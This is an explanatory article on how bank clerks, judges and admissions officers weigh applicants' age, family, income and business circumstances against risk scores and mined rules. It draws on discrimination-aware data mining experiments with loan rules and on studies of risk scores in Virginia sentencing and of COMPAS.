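# How people weigh life circumstances against risk scores when they review algorithmic decisions

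## Risk scores, mined rules and the people who review them

Many institutions use statistics about past cases to make decisions about people. A bank estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, a court estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a university estimates which applications deserve an early look. Often an employee or official sees the estimate before the decision takes effect and can decide differently. Some rely mainly on the number, while others consider the person's whole situation, including age, family, money and health, and what would be right. Psychologists were already arguing over the merits of these two approaches in the 1940s, when the statistics still came from printed tables.

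### How past cases become a score

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as failing to repay a loan. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built an early one with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, then marked each fact 1 or 0 and added up the marks. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable marks committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

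Credit scoring often works the same way. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter with text from 2007 in the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, describes lenders who give points to items on an application form, such as income, length of employment and time at the current address, and then add up the points. Newer models replace the sum with a calculation that is harder to follow, but they keep its central assumption. The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, described that assumption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The assumption is that if you assign a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics who behaved in a certain way, you can predict similar behaviour.

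A 20% chance of default therefore describes a group. Of 100 past borrowers with the same recorded features, about 20 defaulted. Recht shows why a careful forecaster would report that figure. Suppose a share q of the group defaulted and the forecaster gives everyone in it the same forecast p. The penalty for each person, called the Brier score, is (p − y)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The average penalty over the group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. With q at 0.20, the average penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 20% and 0.17 for a forecast of 10% or 30%. A forecaster who has only the recorded features cannot get a lower average penalty than by forecasting the group's rate.

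A cut-off turns the estimate into a recommendation. According to the FDIC, each bank sets its cut-offs according to how much risk it is willing to take, so a cut-off is a policy, and moving it changes nothing about the applicant. On a FICO score, a common US credit score from 300 to 850, a higher number means lower risk, so the bank lends above the cut-off. If the score is a percentage chance of default, the bank lends below it. Some lenders use two scores with a cut-off for each, which leaves a grey area of applicants who pass one and fail the other.

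A score can also come without a cut-off. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied a selective US university where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. They could use it to choose what to read first, but no score led automatically to admission or rejection.

### How to read a mined rule

A mined rule is an "if these features, then this outcome" pattern that software extracts from past records. Its certainty is the share of records matching the premise (the "if" part) that also have the outcome. MPI-SWS's *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides, gives a toy example with four shopping baskets. Three contain items B and D, and all three also contain A, so the rule "if B and D, then A" has a certainty of 100%. Its support, the share of all baskets that contain A, B and D, is 75%.

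The same slides take loan rules from a set of 1,000 German bank records that researchers often use. The rule "If the applicant has no known savings, then deny credit" has a certainty of 18%. The certainty rises to 27% when the premise also requires the applicant to be a divorced, separated or married woman. A rule applies only when every part of its premise holds, so the longer rule does not apply to a man with no known savings. Sex and marital status are protected attributes, which means the law restricts treating people differently because of them.

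Another rule from these records, about loans for used cars, has a certainty of 17%. That rises to 100% when the premise also requires the same kind of marital status and an age of about 53 or more. A reviewer should be wary of the 100%, because long premises match few people and a perfect record over a handful of cases is weak evidence. This is why the rule's support matters too.

Mined rules also describe correlations without explaining them. Berendt and Preibusch (2014), in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, note that these correlations often go against common sense, and that the same feature can count for an applicant in one rule and against them in another. When conflicting rules match the same person, somebody has to combine them, for instance through a vote weighted by each rule's certainty.

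### The reviewer

A reviewer is a person who sees the output of a score or rule and makes, confirms or checks the decision. Reviewers include bank clerks, judges, caseworkers, admissions officers and officials who monitor other people's decisions. An override is a decision that differs from what the score or rule recommends, whether the reviewer refuses a loan that the score supports or grants one that it does not.

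Reviewers may know little about how a score was calculated. In the SCHUFA case, after a lender turned a woman down, the agency told her what her score was and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. But the German court that referred the case to the CJEU observed that the lender did not know the inputs or weights either.

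Reviewers do know about people's lives. Life context means the circumstances of the person under review, such as age, family, income, health or business. The phrase comes from a small study in which Berendt and Preibusch asked 20 people to imagine they were social workers advising loan applicants. From the answers and comments, the researchers concluded that many people preferred to think about the case "in a more holistic way" than in numbers and risk scores. Participants brought in age, family and business, and commented on the ethics of what the people in the scenarios did. The researchers don't say how many participants thought this way, so we can't tell how common it is.

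People using score-based reasoning decide from the numerical output, by comparing a score with a cut-off or by adding up rules, while people using holistic reasoning judge the case as a whole, without fixed weights for its parts. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, distinguish the two by whether a formula applies in the same way to every decision. Someone who judges holistically may give past achievements a lot of weight for one job candidate and little for the next.

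### An applicant at 20%

In an invented case, a 24-year-old who runs a small repair shop asks a bank for a loan. The shop's income has fallen because the owner has been on parental leave. The bank's model estimates a 20% chance of default, above the cut-off of 15%. The application form records the lower income but not the reason for it.

A reviewer who relies on the score would refuse the loan and could give several reasons. About one in five past borrowers with these recorded features defaulted. The bank set 15% as the highest risk it would accept and applies that limit to everyone. Other applicants with a 20% risk had their own explanations for a bad year, and some never got the chance to give them. The estimate already includes the owner's short credit history and low income, so a reviewer who considers them again risks counting them twice.

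A holistic reviewer might start with the parental leave. It explains the drop in income, which is probably temporary, whereas many people in the comparison group may have lost income because they lost customers. A 24-year-old has also had little time to build a credit history. The reviewer might ask whether the applicant's regular customers have stayed, and might also think it wrong to turn someone down for looking after a baby.

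Holistic reviewers are not necessarily lenient. Another holistic reviewer could look at the same shop, see that the owner has a new child, little savings and little time to work, and refuse the loan with more conviction than the score alone would justify. A score-based reviewer at a bank with a 25% cut-off would approve it without hesitation.

The disagreement is old. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected in 1942 to the inference that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport thought the pattern of the delinquent's own life determines whether he will reoffend. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill took the opposite view in medicine, arguing that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients. Hill's argument also applies to the holistic reviewer, whose sense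 that this shop will recover presumably comes from having seen other shops.

### Which facts, and how to combine them

Which facts a reviewer uses is a separate question from how the reviewer combines them, so whether a review is score-based or holistic does not settle whether it includes life context. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* shaped the field, insisted on this distinction. In Recht's account, Meehl allowed any data, including interviews and life history, provided that the formula and the human expert received the same information.

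A human impression can therefore go into a formula. Neumann et al. (2021) give the example of adding up a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights. The interviewer forms the rating by judgement, and the formula fixes how much it counts. The bank could do likewise with the repair shop, as one of four possible procedures:

| | Fixed formula | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the facts in the model** | Compare 20% with 15% and refuse. | Reread the recorded income and credit history, and decide how much each should matter this time. |
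| **Life context as well** | Rate the shop's prospects after the leave from 0 to 5, take off a set number of percentage points for each step, and compare the result with 15%. | Ask about the leave and the customers, then decide on the case as a whole. |

The two complaints need different fixes. If the bank never asked about parental leave, it can add a question to the form. But if no fixed weight suits every family, a longer form will not help, and the bank has to give somebody discretion. Kuncel and colleagues interpret earlier research reviews as showing that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it, which would favour the lower left box of the table.

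However, a form can cover only the relevant facts that its designers thought of in advance, and they cannot think of everything.

### Three reasons for departing from a score

Meehl's example of an unforeseen fact is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero, however good the table of past Fridays. The broken leg is outside information, meaning a fact the model lacked. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) offers such information as one explanation for why human judgement keeps a central role in high-stakes prediction even though simple formulas often outperform experts.

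The repair shop's parental leave is weaker evidence than a broken leg, which almost settles the question. The leave changes the 20% by an amount that nobody at the bank has measured. Meehl accepted that an expert might be good at noticing such exceptions, but he still wanted somebody to count how often the expert was right about them.

A reviewer can also accept the 20% and still grant the loan, on the ground that people should not lose access to credit for having cared for a child. That reason is moral and has no bearing on whether the prediction is accurate. Sentencing may provide a real example. Lee and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac on felony cases in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. The leniency alone does not show the judges' motives, since some may have thought young people were less blameworthy and others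 may have thought the scores were too high.

A reviewer who thinks the scores are too high, with no particular fact about the defendant in mind, distrusts the model. The reasons can be mundane. According to the FDIC, when a lender does not report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model may substitute the highest balance the customer ever drew. The customer then appears to be using far more of the available credit than they really are, and the score drops. Models also become less accurate as the population changes, and Recht points out that medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades though they lose their value within years. Even a new model is one of several that its builders could have chosen. Lee and colleagues trained two models on slightly different past data. The models had similar overall accuracy but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale.

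A reviewer who writes "parental leave" in the file has not yet explained why it matters. The reviewer may expect the applicant's income to recover, and a later default would count against that reason. A default would not undermine the view that a bank should not penalise parents. Distrust of the model has wider consequences than either reason because an outdated model affects every applicant's score. A reviewer who sets aside the repair shop's score because the model is outdated should therefore doubt the next applicant's score too.

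### Decisions with and without a later outcome

Researchers can check a reviewer's decisions against outcomes only if they can later find out what happened. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, though only for the loans it granted, and a court can find out whether the police arrested a released defendant again. With enough such cases, a researcher can use these outcomes to compare the reviewer's overrides with the score's recommendations.

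If a judge spares a 19-year-old from prison, a later arrest would bear on whether the risk estimate was right, but it would not settle whether he deserved mercy.

University admission decisions are harder to judge as right or wrong. Researchers do use students' later grades to judge selection methods, but admissions officers are also putting together a class that has to serve several competing goals, and Lee and colleagues treat their decisions as having no objectively correct answer. At that university, a model trained on past admission decisions produced the score, which estimated an applicant's probability of admission. An officer who disagrees with a high score is disagreeing with what earlier officers would probably have done, and no later event will show which of them was right.

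## Loan experiments with mined rules

After the small study in which many participants seemed to prefer a holistic view of the case, Berendt and Preibusch ran a large experiment on how people reason with mined rules. It tested what happens when a tool hides or highlights the rules that involve protected attributes. They invented the loan applicants, which let them decide in advance which answers counted as right.

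### Advising a client

In the earlier, smaller study, *Exploring Discrimination*, Berendt and Preibusch (2012) tested a program called DCUBE-GUI on 20 people without specialist training. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. DCUBE-GUI charts rules that an older program, DCUBE, mines from past records. DCUBE builds on *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, in which Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini looked for unfair treatment in records of decisions that people had made. A risky feature in such a chart may therefore mark applicants whom earlier decision-makers treated badly, whether or not those applicants would have repaid.

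In each of nine scenarios, participants playing a social worker saw charts of the risk associated with a client's individual features, such as being a foreign worker, and with pairs of features, such as being a young foreign worker. They then had to choose the best advice, which was a way to ask for the loan that avoided the most damaging features and used any favourable ones. Participants did well on most of this and readily found the right recommendation. But the researchers had deliberately made the charts clear-cut, and participants looked at screenshots and picked from a list of answers.

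The researchers did not report how many participants thought holistically, and the social worker role probably encouraged them to. A social worker's advice has to suit the client's life, so it is natural to consider the client's children or business. Someone who does that for a client may not do it when deciding whether to lend a bank's money, and the study had no bank clerks for comparison.

### How rules vote

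The large experiment needed a task with a definite right answer, so Berendt and Preibusch had participants combine conflicting rules by a vote. Suppose an applicant matches these four invented rules:

| Features in the rule | Direction | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status and a permitted feature | For approval | 0.80 |
| Two permitted features | For approval | 0.55 |
| Nationality and a permitted feature | Against approval | 0.50 |
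| Two permitted features | Against approval | 0.65 |

The reviewer averages the certainties on each side, which gives (0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675 for approval and (0.50 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.575 against, so the result is approval. If the bank is not allowed to use marital status or nationality, the reviewer has to drop one rule from each side. This leaves 0.55 for approval and 0.65 against, so the result changes to refusal.

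A reviewer can easily stop after dropping only the nationality rule, which they drop because it hurts the applicant. They then compare 0.675 with 0.65 and still approve.

A protected attribute also disqualifies the other conditions in its rule. If the 0.80 rule requires the applicant to be married and own a car, the reviewer has to ignore the car as well. Averaging also has an odd effect, because the 0.55 rule counts in the applicant's favour but lowers the favourable average from 0.80 to 0.675.

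### Two roles and three displays

Berendt and Preibusch built this kind of reversal into every assessed task of the large experiment, described in *Better decision support through exploratory DADM*. DADM, or discrimination-aware data mining, is the attempt to keep unjust distinctions out of mined rules or to expose them. The researchers recruited 215 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and paid each $6, plus up to $1.50 for good performance.

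Some participants played a bank clerk and decided whether to grant each loan. Others worked for an imaginary anti-discrimination agency and judged whether the bank was likely to grant it. Within each role, the researchers randomly gave people one of three displays:

- The plain display showed all four rules, including one favourable and one unfavourable rule with a protected attribute.
- The highlighted display showed the same rules and marked those two in red.
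- The hidden display showed four rules with the same certainties but only permitted features.

The right answer therefore depended on the display. With the certainties in the example, participants who saw the plain or highlighted display should drop two rules and refuse the loan, while those who saw the hidden display had nothing to drop and should approve it. Participants with the hidden display also got replacements for the hidden rules, which made hiding look less harmful than it would be in a real bank, where deleting rules from the tool leaves fewer of them.

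All participants read the same description of each applicant, with nine permitted features and three protected ones. After deciding, they marked each of 12 possible reasons as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant. They did three practice tasks with feedback and then six assessed tasks without it. The instructions prohibited using gender, marital status, nationality or age. US credit law has exceptions to its ban on such distinctions, but the researchers left them out to keep the task manageable for people without legal training.

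| Role | Display | Participants | Assessed decisions | Comments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Plain | 33 | 198 | 2.9 |
| Bank | Hidden | 37 | 222 | 2.7 |
| Bank | Highlighted | 41 | 246 | 4.1 |
| Agency | Plain | 32 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Agency | Hidden | 40 | 240 | 2.6 |
| Agency | Highlighted | 32 | 192 | 4.0 |

### Which display helped whom

In both roles, people made significantly more correct decisions with the hidden or highlighted display than with the plain one. For instance, agency participants with the hidden display got 184 of 240 decisions (76.7%) right. The researchers found no other significant effect on correctness, so neither role was clearly better at the task. The better decisions did not take longer.

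General leniency cannot explain why the hidden display did well. Approval was the right answer in only two of its six assessed tasks, compared with four of six for the highlighted display. Someone who approved every loan would have scored 33% with the hidden display and 67% with the highlighted one.

The poor results with the plain display are harder to interpret because people who saw it had to remember the instruction, spot the two forbidden rules without help and redo the averages. A participant who forgot the instruction gave the same wrong answer as one who thought nationality should count. The experiment is good evidence that a display can spare people a step they often get wrong, but much weaker evidence of how prejudiced they were.

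Participants also judged their own performance poorly. More than half believed they had answered correctly, but the correlation between this belief and the number of correct decisions was only 0.26.

Participants' stated reasons showed a difference between the roles. Berendt and Preibusch first scored how well people avoided protected attributes. They gave credit for a reason if it was a permitted feature from a usable rule and the participant ticked it in the right direction. By this measure, bank clerks did best with the hidden display, then the highlighted one, then the plain one. Participants at the agency did about equally well with the hidden and highlighted displays, and worse with the plain one.

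They then rescored the reasons with monitoring in mind, crediting participants for ticking any feature, protected or not, in the direction the displayed rule gave it. Bank clerks still did best with the hidden display, while agency participants did best with the highlighted one.

The researchers conclude from these results that hiding suits people who make decisions and highlighting suits people who monitor them. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because the advantage of highlighting over hiding at the agency had a p-value of 0.02, which missed the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01.

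The second scoring also has a weakness that better statistics would not fix. If a rule counted nationality against the applicant, a participant who ticked nationality as "unfavourable" lost credit under the first scoring and gained it under the second. But a participant who agreed with the bank would tick the same box as one who was monitoring it carefully and wanted to show that it had used nationality.

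### Protected attributes that people supplied themselves

Some people gave protected attributes as reasons even when no rule on their screen contained one. Among the 37 bank clerks with the hidden display, between 3% and 14% did so, or one to five people. This range appears to cover the different tasks.

Part of the explanation is that the hidden display removed protected attributes only from the rules, while the applicant's description still contained three. The list of possible reasons included those three and a fourth, marital status, which appeared nowhere else, yet some people ticked it. Some of them seem to have inferred that an applicant with children was married. But the list may also have caused some of the errors. The researchers compare this with the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, which most people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah.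 People tend to work with the information in a question, so a clerk with no checklist might never have thought of marital status.

In the plain and highlighted displays, people who named a protected attribute chose attributes that appeared in the rules more often than expected from the make-up of the list. Berendt and Preibusch suggest that highlighting an attribute in red may bring it to mind and so prompt the thoughts the tool is meant to prevent.

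Participants' comments help to explain their mistakes. Many took discrimination to mean gender or nationality and overlooked age and marital status. Some seem to have noticed a protected attribute only when it hurt the applicant, although a rule that favours married people disadvantages unmarried people. The ratings weakly support this second explanation. Participants marked "irrelevant" for 80% of the protected attributes that a rule had counted against the applicant and 75% of those that a rule had counted in the applicant's favour, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

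One participant compromised by lowering a rule's certainty "a little bit" because the rule included the applicant's being female. With the four rules above, lowering the nationality rule from 0.50 to 0.40 would still lead to approval, by 0.675 to 0.525, while removing both protected rules would lead to a refusal. Partial corrections may feel fair, but in this task the forbidden rule usually still determines the result.

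Age is a particular problem for anyone who wants reviewers to consider life context. Berendt and Preibusch mentioned age among the things holistic thinkers considered in the small study, but in the large study, giving age as a reason was discriminatory by definition. A reviewer in the large study would therefore have broken the rules by excusing the 24-year-old repair shop owner's short credit history because of the owner's youth, even though the same reasoning would have looked thoughtful in the small study.

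### What participants wrote

Participants could comment after every task and again at the end. They wrote about 700 comments in total, an average of 3.3 each. The researchers sorted the comments into a few main kinds, all of which appeared with every display and in both roles.

Some comments only described the arithmetic, such as "The negative risk factors outweigh the positive certainty". Others explained how the writer had avoided discrimination, for example by ignoring two rules because they used age and nationality. This is still score-based reasoning, because the writer excluded some rules and then added up the rest.

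In many other comments, people judged the loan as they would a real one. One person thought the loan was acceptable because of its length and small size. Another wrote "Owns a car, so there's collateral", meaning property the bank could take if the borrower failed to pay. A third, reviewing a business loan, would "want to see a business plan before approval".

The first of these three people gave their own weight to facts in the description, the second added some knowledge about lending, and the third wanted outside information. Only the first two could act on their thoughts, because the task required a yes or no and offered no way to ask for documents. A real loan officer who wanted a business plan would presumably request one before deciding.

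The large experiment therefore gives limited support to the small one. People reasoned about the applicant's circumstances even when they played a bank clerk and the task was a sum with a right answer. But again, we don't know how common this was. Berendt and Preibusch report that 32 participants found the attention checks confusing, but they do not count those who reasoned about collateral or business plans. The people who commented most may also differ from those who only did the sum.

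*Toward Accountable Discrimination Aware Data Mining* (Berendt and Preibusch, 2017) returned to the reasons people report when they assess whether a loan "should or would be granted", the same two questions that the bank and agency roles had posed. It argues that discrimination typically arises from a combination of human and machine reasoning, so methods that only clean up the rules cannot solve the problem, and it proposes changes to the design of data mining tools. The clerks who brought in marital status when no rule mentioned it fit this argument well.

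Stated reasons are weaker evidence of what caused a decision. In the 2014 task, participants decided first and filled in the list of reasons afterwards, so someone who approved a loan on instinct could tick reasons that made the approval look sensible. A participant could also let nationality sway the decision, then remember the instruction and tick "irrelevant".

### What counted as a correct decision

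Before the assessed tasks, the researchers told participants to follow their employer's policy of relying on statistically validated results. They added that people "need not follow the statistical analyses blindly" and should use judgement where needed. But an answer counted as correct only if it matched the one the permitted rules produced. A participant who followed the advice to use judgement and approved a loan because the applicant owned a car could therefore be marked wrong despite having a sensible reason.

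The researchers picked the features for each rule at random from a set of loan-related ones, and some participants complained that the rules were unrealistic. The applicants were fictional, so none could repay or default. Knowledge of how loans work could improve a participant's score only by luck, so the scores don't show that judgement made the decisions worse.

Berendt and Preibusch used random rules to see how people handle mined rules that go against common sense, as real ones often do, and to get results that did not depend on a particular mining program. The design works well for testing whether a display helps people follow a ban on certain attributes, but it cannot show whether a reviewer should trust the rules.

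Another problem with the agency role is that participants had to judge whether the bank was likely to grant the loan, which depends on how honest the bank is. With the four rules above, a bank that ignored the law would approve the loan. A participant who expected this and answered "likely" would have made a reasonable prediction about a dishonest bank, but the researchers would have marked it wrong. They acknowledge that people understood the role differently and that some saw themselves as the bank's consultants.

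Other measures of fairness give the reviewer more discretion. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 350 participants reviewed a model's predictions about whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The instructions asked them to follow the 80% rule, under which the acceptance rate for the disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the other group. Among the first ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A reviewer who followed every prediction would therefore accept women at two-thirds of the men's rate, which is below the 80% threshold. The reviewer could raise the women's rate by approving another woman because of her car or her business plan, and that reason would not count as a mistake. But the rule does not measure whether she was a good choice.

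### Hiding and highlighting outside the laboratory

Removing protected attributes from a real model is harder than removing them from an invented display. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2020) objects to hiding them because this makes the model less accurate and fails to achieve its aim, since a model can infer a person's gender from features such as address and occupation. The experiment's display that hid these attributes did not allow such inferences, because its random rules contained no systematic traces of them. Its good results may therefore overstate what a bank would gain.

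Hiding features also makes some kinds of unfairness hard to find. Berendt and Preibusch give the example of mothers at work. Being a parent is a weak predictor of gender, so a program that searches for stand-ins for gender may miss a rule that hurts mothers. An analyst who can see both features may notice the combination. If an institution never records an attribute such as nationality, its monitors can't spot combinations that involve it.

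But highlighting can also miss attributes that matter, because somebody has to decide which ones to mark. *Algorithmic discrimination*, an encyclopedia entry (Berendt, 2020), mentions prediction models that led to worse outcomes for people who had a single parent or had shopped for guitars. Having a single parent may stand in for ethnicity. Shopping for guitars matches no group that the law obviously protects, but customers might still feel unfairly treated. A display that marks a fixed list of four attributes would leave both unmarked, in the same colour as income.

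There is still a good argument for hiding an attribute. Berendt and Preibusch cite research on scientific peer review and job applications suggesting that people make less biased choices when they do not know an author's name or an applicant's gender. Those reviewers did not see the attribute anywhere, whereas the clerks in the loan experiment could read it in the applicant's description. A bank that wants the same benefit would have to remove the attribute from the whole file, which might mean removing life context as well. For example, it is difficult to tell a reviewer about the repair shop owner's parental leave without revealing that the owner has a child.

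### From online participants to loan officers

The participants in the large experiment were not professional reviewers, but a quarter had worked with financial information and 73% had applied for a loan. Half of those who had applied had been turned down at least once, and half of all participants said they had experienced discrimination. They may therefore have sympathised with the applicants in the experiment more than a loan officer would. The experiment also did not reproduce a loan officer's colleagues, targets or record of past mistakes.

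Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with loan officers and mined rules. In the closest comparison, *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and de Haas gave real business loan applications to 334 loan officers in Turkey and randomly changed the applicant's gender, but they did not use mined rules. According to their summary on the economics website VoxEU, each officer assessed eight applications that a partner bank had recently received. The researchers knew how the loans had turned out and rewarded officers for their decisions. A study of mined rules could use this design to check whether a reviewer's hunch about collateral was right.

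The Turkish officers approved men and women at the same rate, but they were 26% more likely to ask for a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not) when the same application had a woman's name on it. The effect was mostly among young and inexperienced officers. Berendt and Preibusch recorded only a yes or no for each loan, so their experiment could not have detected this kind of unequal treatment.

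## How age, family, income and business circumstances count

In the loan experiments, Berendt and Preibusch decided in advance which facts participants could use. In courts, banks and child-welfare agencies, many circumstances that sway a reviewer have already affected the score, sometimes in the opposite direction. A defendant's youth, for example, raises the predicted risk of another crime, but many judges treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence.

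*Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), helps explain how this happens. A judge may have information that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. But some of what a judge notices, such as a defendant's manner in court, may reveal little about the future. Judges also have aims besides prediction, including punishment and deterrence.

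### Age

The Virginia research behind the earlier example of judges sparing young defendants shows this conflict in detail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how a risk score the state introduced in July 2002 changed sentencing for people with felony convictions for drugs, theft or fraud. The score applied to those who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The total was meant to predict a new felony conviction within three years.

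Virginia set the cut-off to identify the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk. If someone scored below it, the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter stay in jail. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added only nine.

To find out whether judges used the score, the researchers compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who should have differed only in the recommendation. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The researchers also compared sentencing before and after the score was introduced, using defendants who did not qualify for it to account for other changes over time. Sentences became about 10% longer for the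 fifth of defendants with the highest estimated scores and about 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest. The overall incarceration rate did not change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to get an alternative to jail or prison than older defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. This was true both below the cut-off, where judges granted alternatives to 44% of defendants, and above it, where they granted them to 16%.

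The researchers then simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the score. Defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their sentences would have grown by roughly half. The actual increases were four percentage points and about 12%. The score made sentencing harsher for young people, but judges prevented most of the increase that strict compliance would have caused.

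In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that incarceration would have fallen overall if judges had strictly followed the score. Judges spared some young defendants, but they also rejected more than half of the recommendations to keep low-risk defendants out of jail or prison.

The judges may have been showing mercy, or they may have thought the score was wrong about these defendants. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score with more detail about criminal history, and it did not help predict whom the judges would spare. This is some evidence against the idea that judges were spotting low-risk people whom the official score had missed. But the second score also used only recorded facts, so it could not reflect other things a judge knew, such as that a defendant had just moved away from the friends he stole with.

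Comparing people with the same score can also make judges seem to favour youth when they are weighing something else. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old both have 25 points. The younger defendant gets 13 of those points for age and 12 for everything else, while the older one may have earned all 25 from other facts, such as earlier convictions. A judge who cares mainly about criminal record could then favour the 20-year-old without giving any weight to youth. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing defendants with the same recommended sentence, which also reflects criminal record, but they may not have removed it.

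Some of the leniency may have come from prosecutors rather than judges. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence.

#### How much of a score is age?

Virginia published its points, but some companies keep their formulas secret. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, tried to work out what goes into COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many US courts use. They measured how well other facts about 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, could predict their COMPAS scores.

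Age alone explained 57% of the variation in COMPAS scores for violent reoffending. This means that if you guessed each defendant's score using the average for their age instead of the overall average, the total of the squared errors would fall by about 57%. Criminal history, including the current charge, explained only about 20% by the same measure.

| Facts used to predict the violent reoffending score | Variation explained |
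|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Current charge and criminal history | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of earlier arrests | 68% |
| All the facts the researchers had | 72% |

Age explained a further 48% of the variation after the researchers accounted for the other facts. Some of this could reflect employment, which tends to differ with age and was missing from their data. Age mattered less in the COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind, where it explained 27% of the variation on its own. These percentages measure how much age explains the scores, not how well the scores predict crime.

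Stevenson and Slobogin also looked at eight tools with public formulas. In each one, being 18 rather than 50 changed the score by at least as much as the criminal history measure they chose for comparison.

Youth can both raise risk and lower blame, because young people tend to be more impulsive and more easily influenced by their friends. If a 19-year-old stole a car because his friends dared him to, a judge might blame him less than a 40-year-old who planned the theft alone. The judge might also expect him to give in if his friends dared him again.

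Stevenson and Slobogin warn that "high risk" sounds like a description of someone's character. A judge who does not know how much of the score comes from age may assume that the defendant did something to deserve the label. Youth would then make the defendant seem more blameworthy, even though people generally don't think it should.

Leniency towards the young is also less consistent than the Virginia results might suggest. Stevenson and Slobogin cite Wu and Spohn's analysis of about 60 studies on age and sentencing. Older offenders got longer sentences in 40% of the studies and shorter ones in 57%. Results varied less among the studies that controlled better for other differences between cases.

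The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a US federal tool, underestimates reoffending by younger offenders and overestimates it by older ones, according to Palo Alto University's summary of research on the tool. A lenient judge therefore shouldn't assume that scores exaggerate the risk from young people. The judge can still believe that a 19-year-old deserves another chance, but the case for that would have to rest on how much the person is to blame or on the harm that prison does to young people.

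### Income and work

Low income usually worsens a loan applicant's score, and criminal risk scores often include employment. Virginia's did, and COMPAS has a scale for work and education. A reviewer may treat a poor defendant more leniently because poverty can make the offence more understandable, or more harshly because it can make another offence seem more likely.

An experiment suggests that seeing a risk score can change how judges react to a defendant's poverty. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to read about a man with a drug conviction and choose probation, jail or prison. They randomly gave each judge one of four versions of the case. The man was either a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with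 a degree, and the file either included risk information or left it out. When included, the risk information was the same for both men.

Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the experiment, gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison:

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 45.8% | 61.2% |
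| Richer | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer man without the risk information, but towards the richer man with it. The information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the richer man's by about the same amount.

Skeem and colleagues think the judges first considered blame, so the labourer's hard life partly explained his offence, while the technician had little excuse. The risk information then drew their attention to the future, where a degree and a steady job look reassuring and a lack of them looks worrying. This explanation fits the results well, but the sentences they imposed can't alone show what the judges were thinking.

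The poorer man did worse because judges interpreted the same score differently for the two men. A bank or court could therefore remove income from its formula and still have this problem if reviewers saw the person's job in the file.

The experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect. The researchers chose a case with a moderate to high risk, where a judge could reasonably choose either probation or jail. They used a short written description, so income stood out more than it would after a real hearing. An average of only 85 judges read each version, so each of the four percentages is imprecise. The researchers had tentatively expected that risk information would not change how judges treated richer and poorer defendants, so the reversal needs confirmation from another study.

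In Virginia, judges who had access to risk scores were more likely to spare unemployed defendants than employed defendants with the same score. This may not contradict the experiment's result. Unemployment added to the Virginia score, so an unemployed defendant needed fewer points from other facts to reach the same total. As with age, some of the apparent sympathy for the unemployed could have been a response to a lighter criminal record. The Virginia cover sheet also presented a low-risk score as a recommendation for leniency, whereas the judges in the experiment saw a moderate to high risk.

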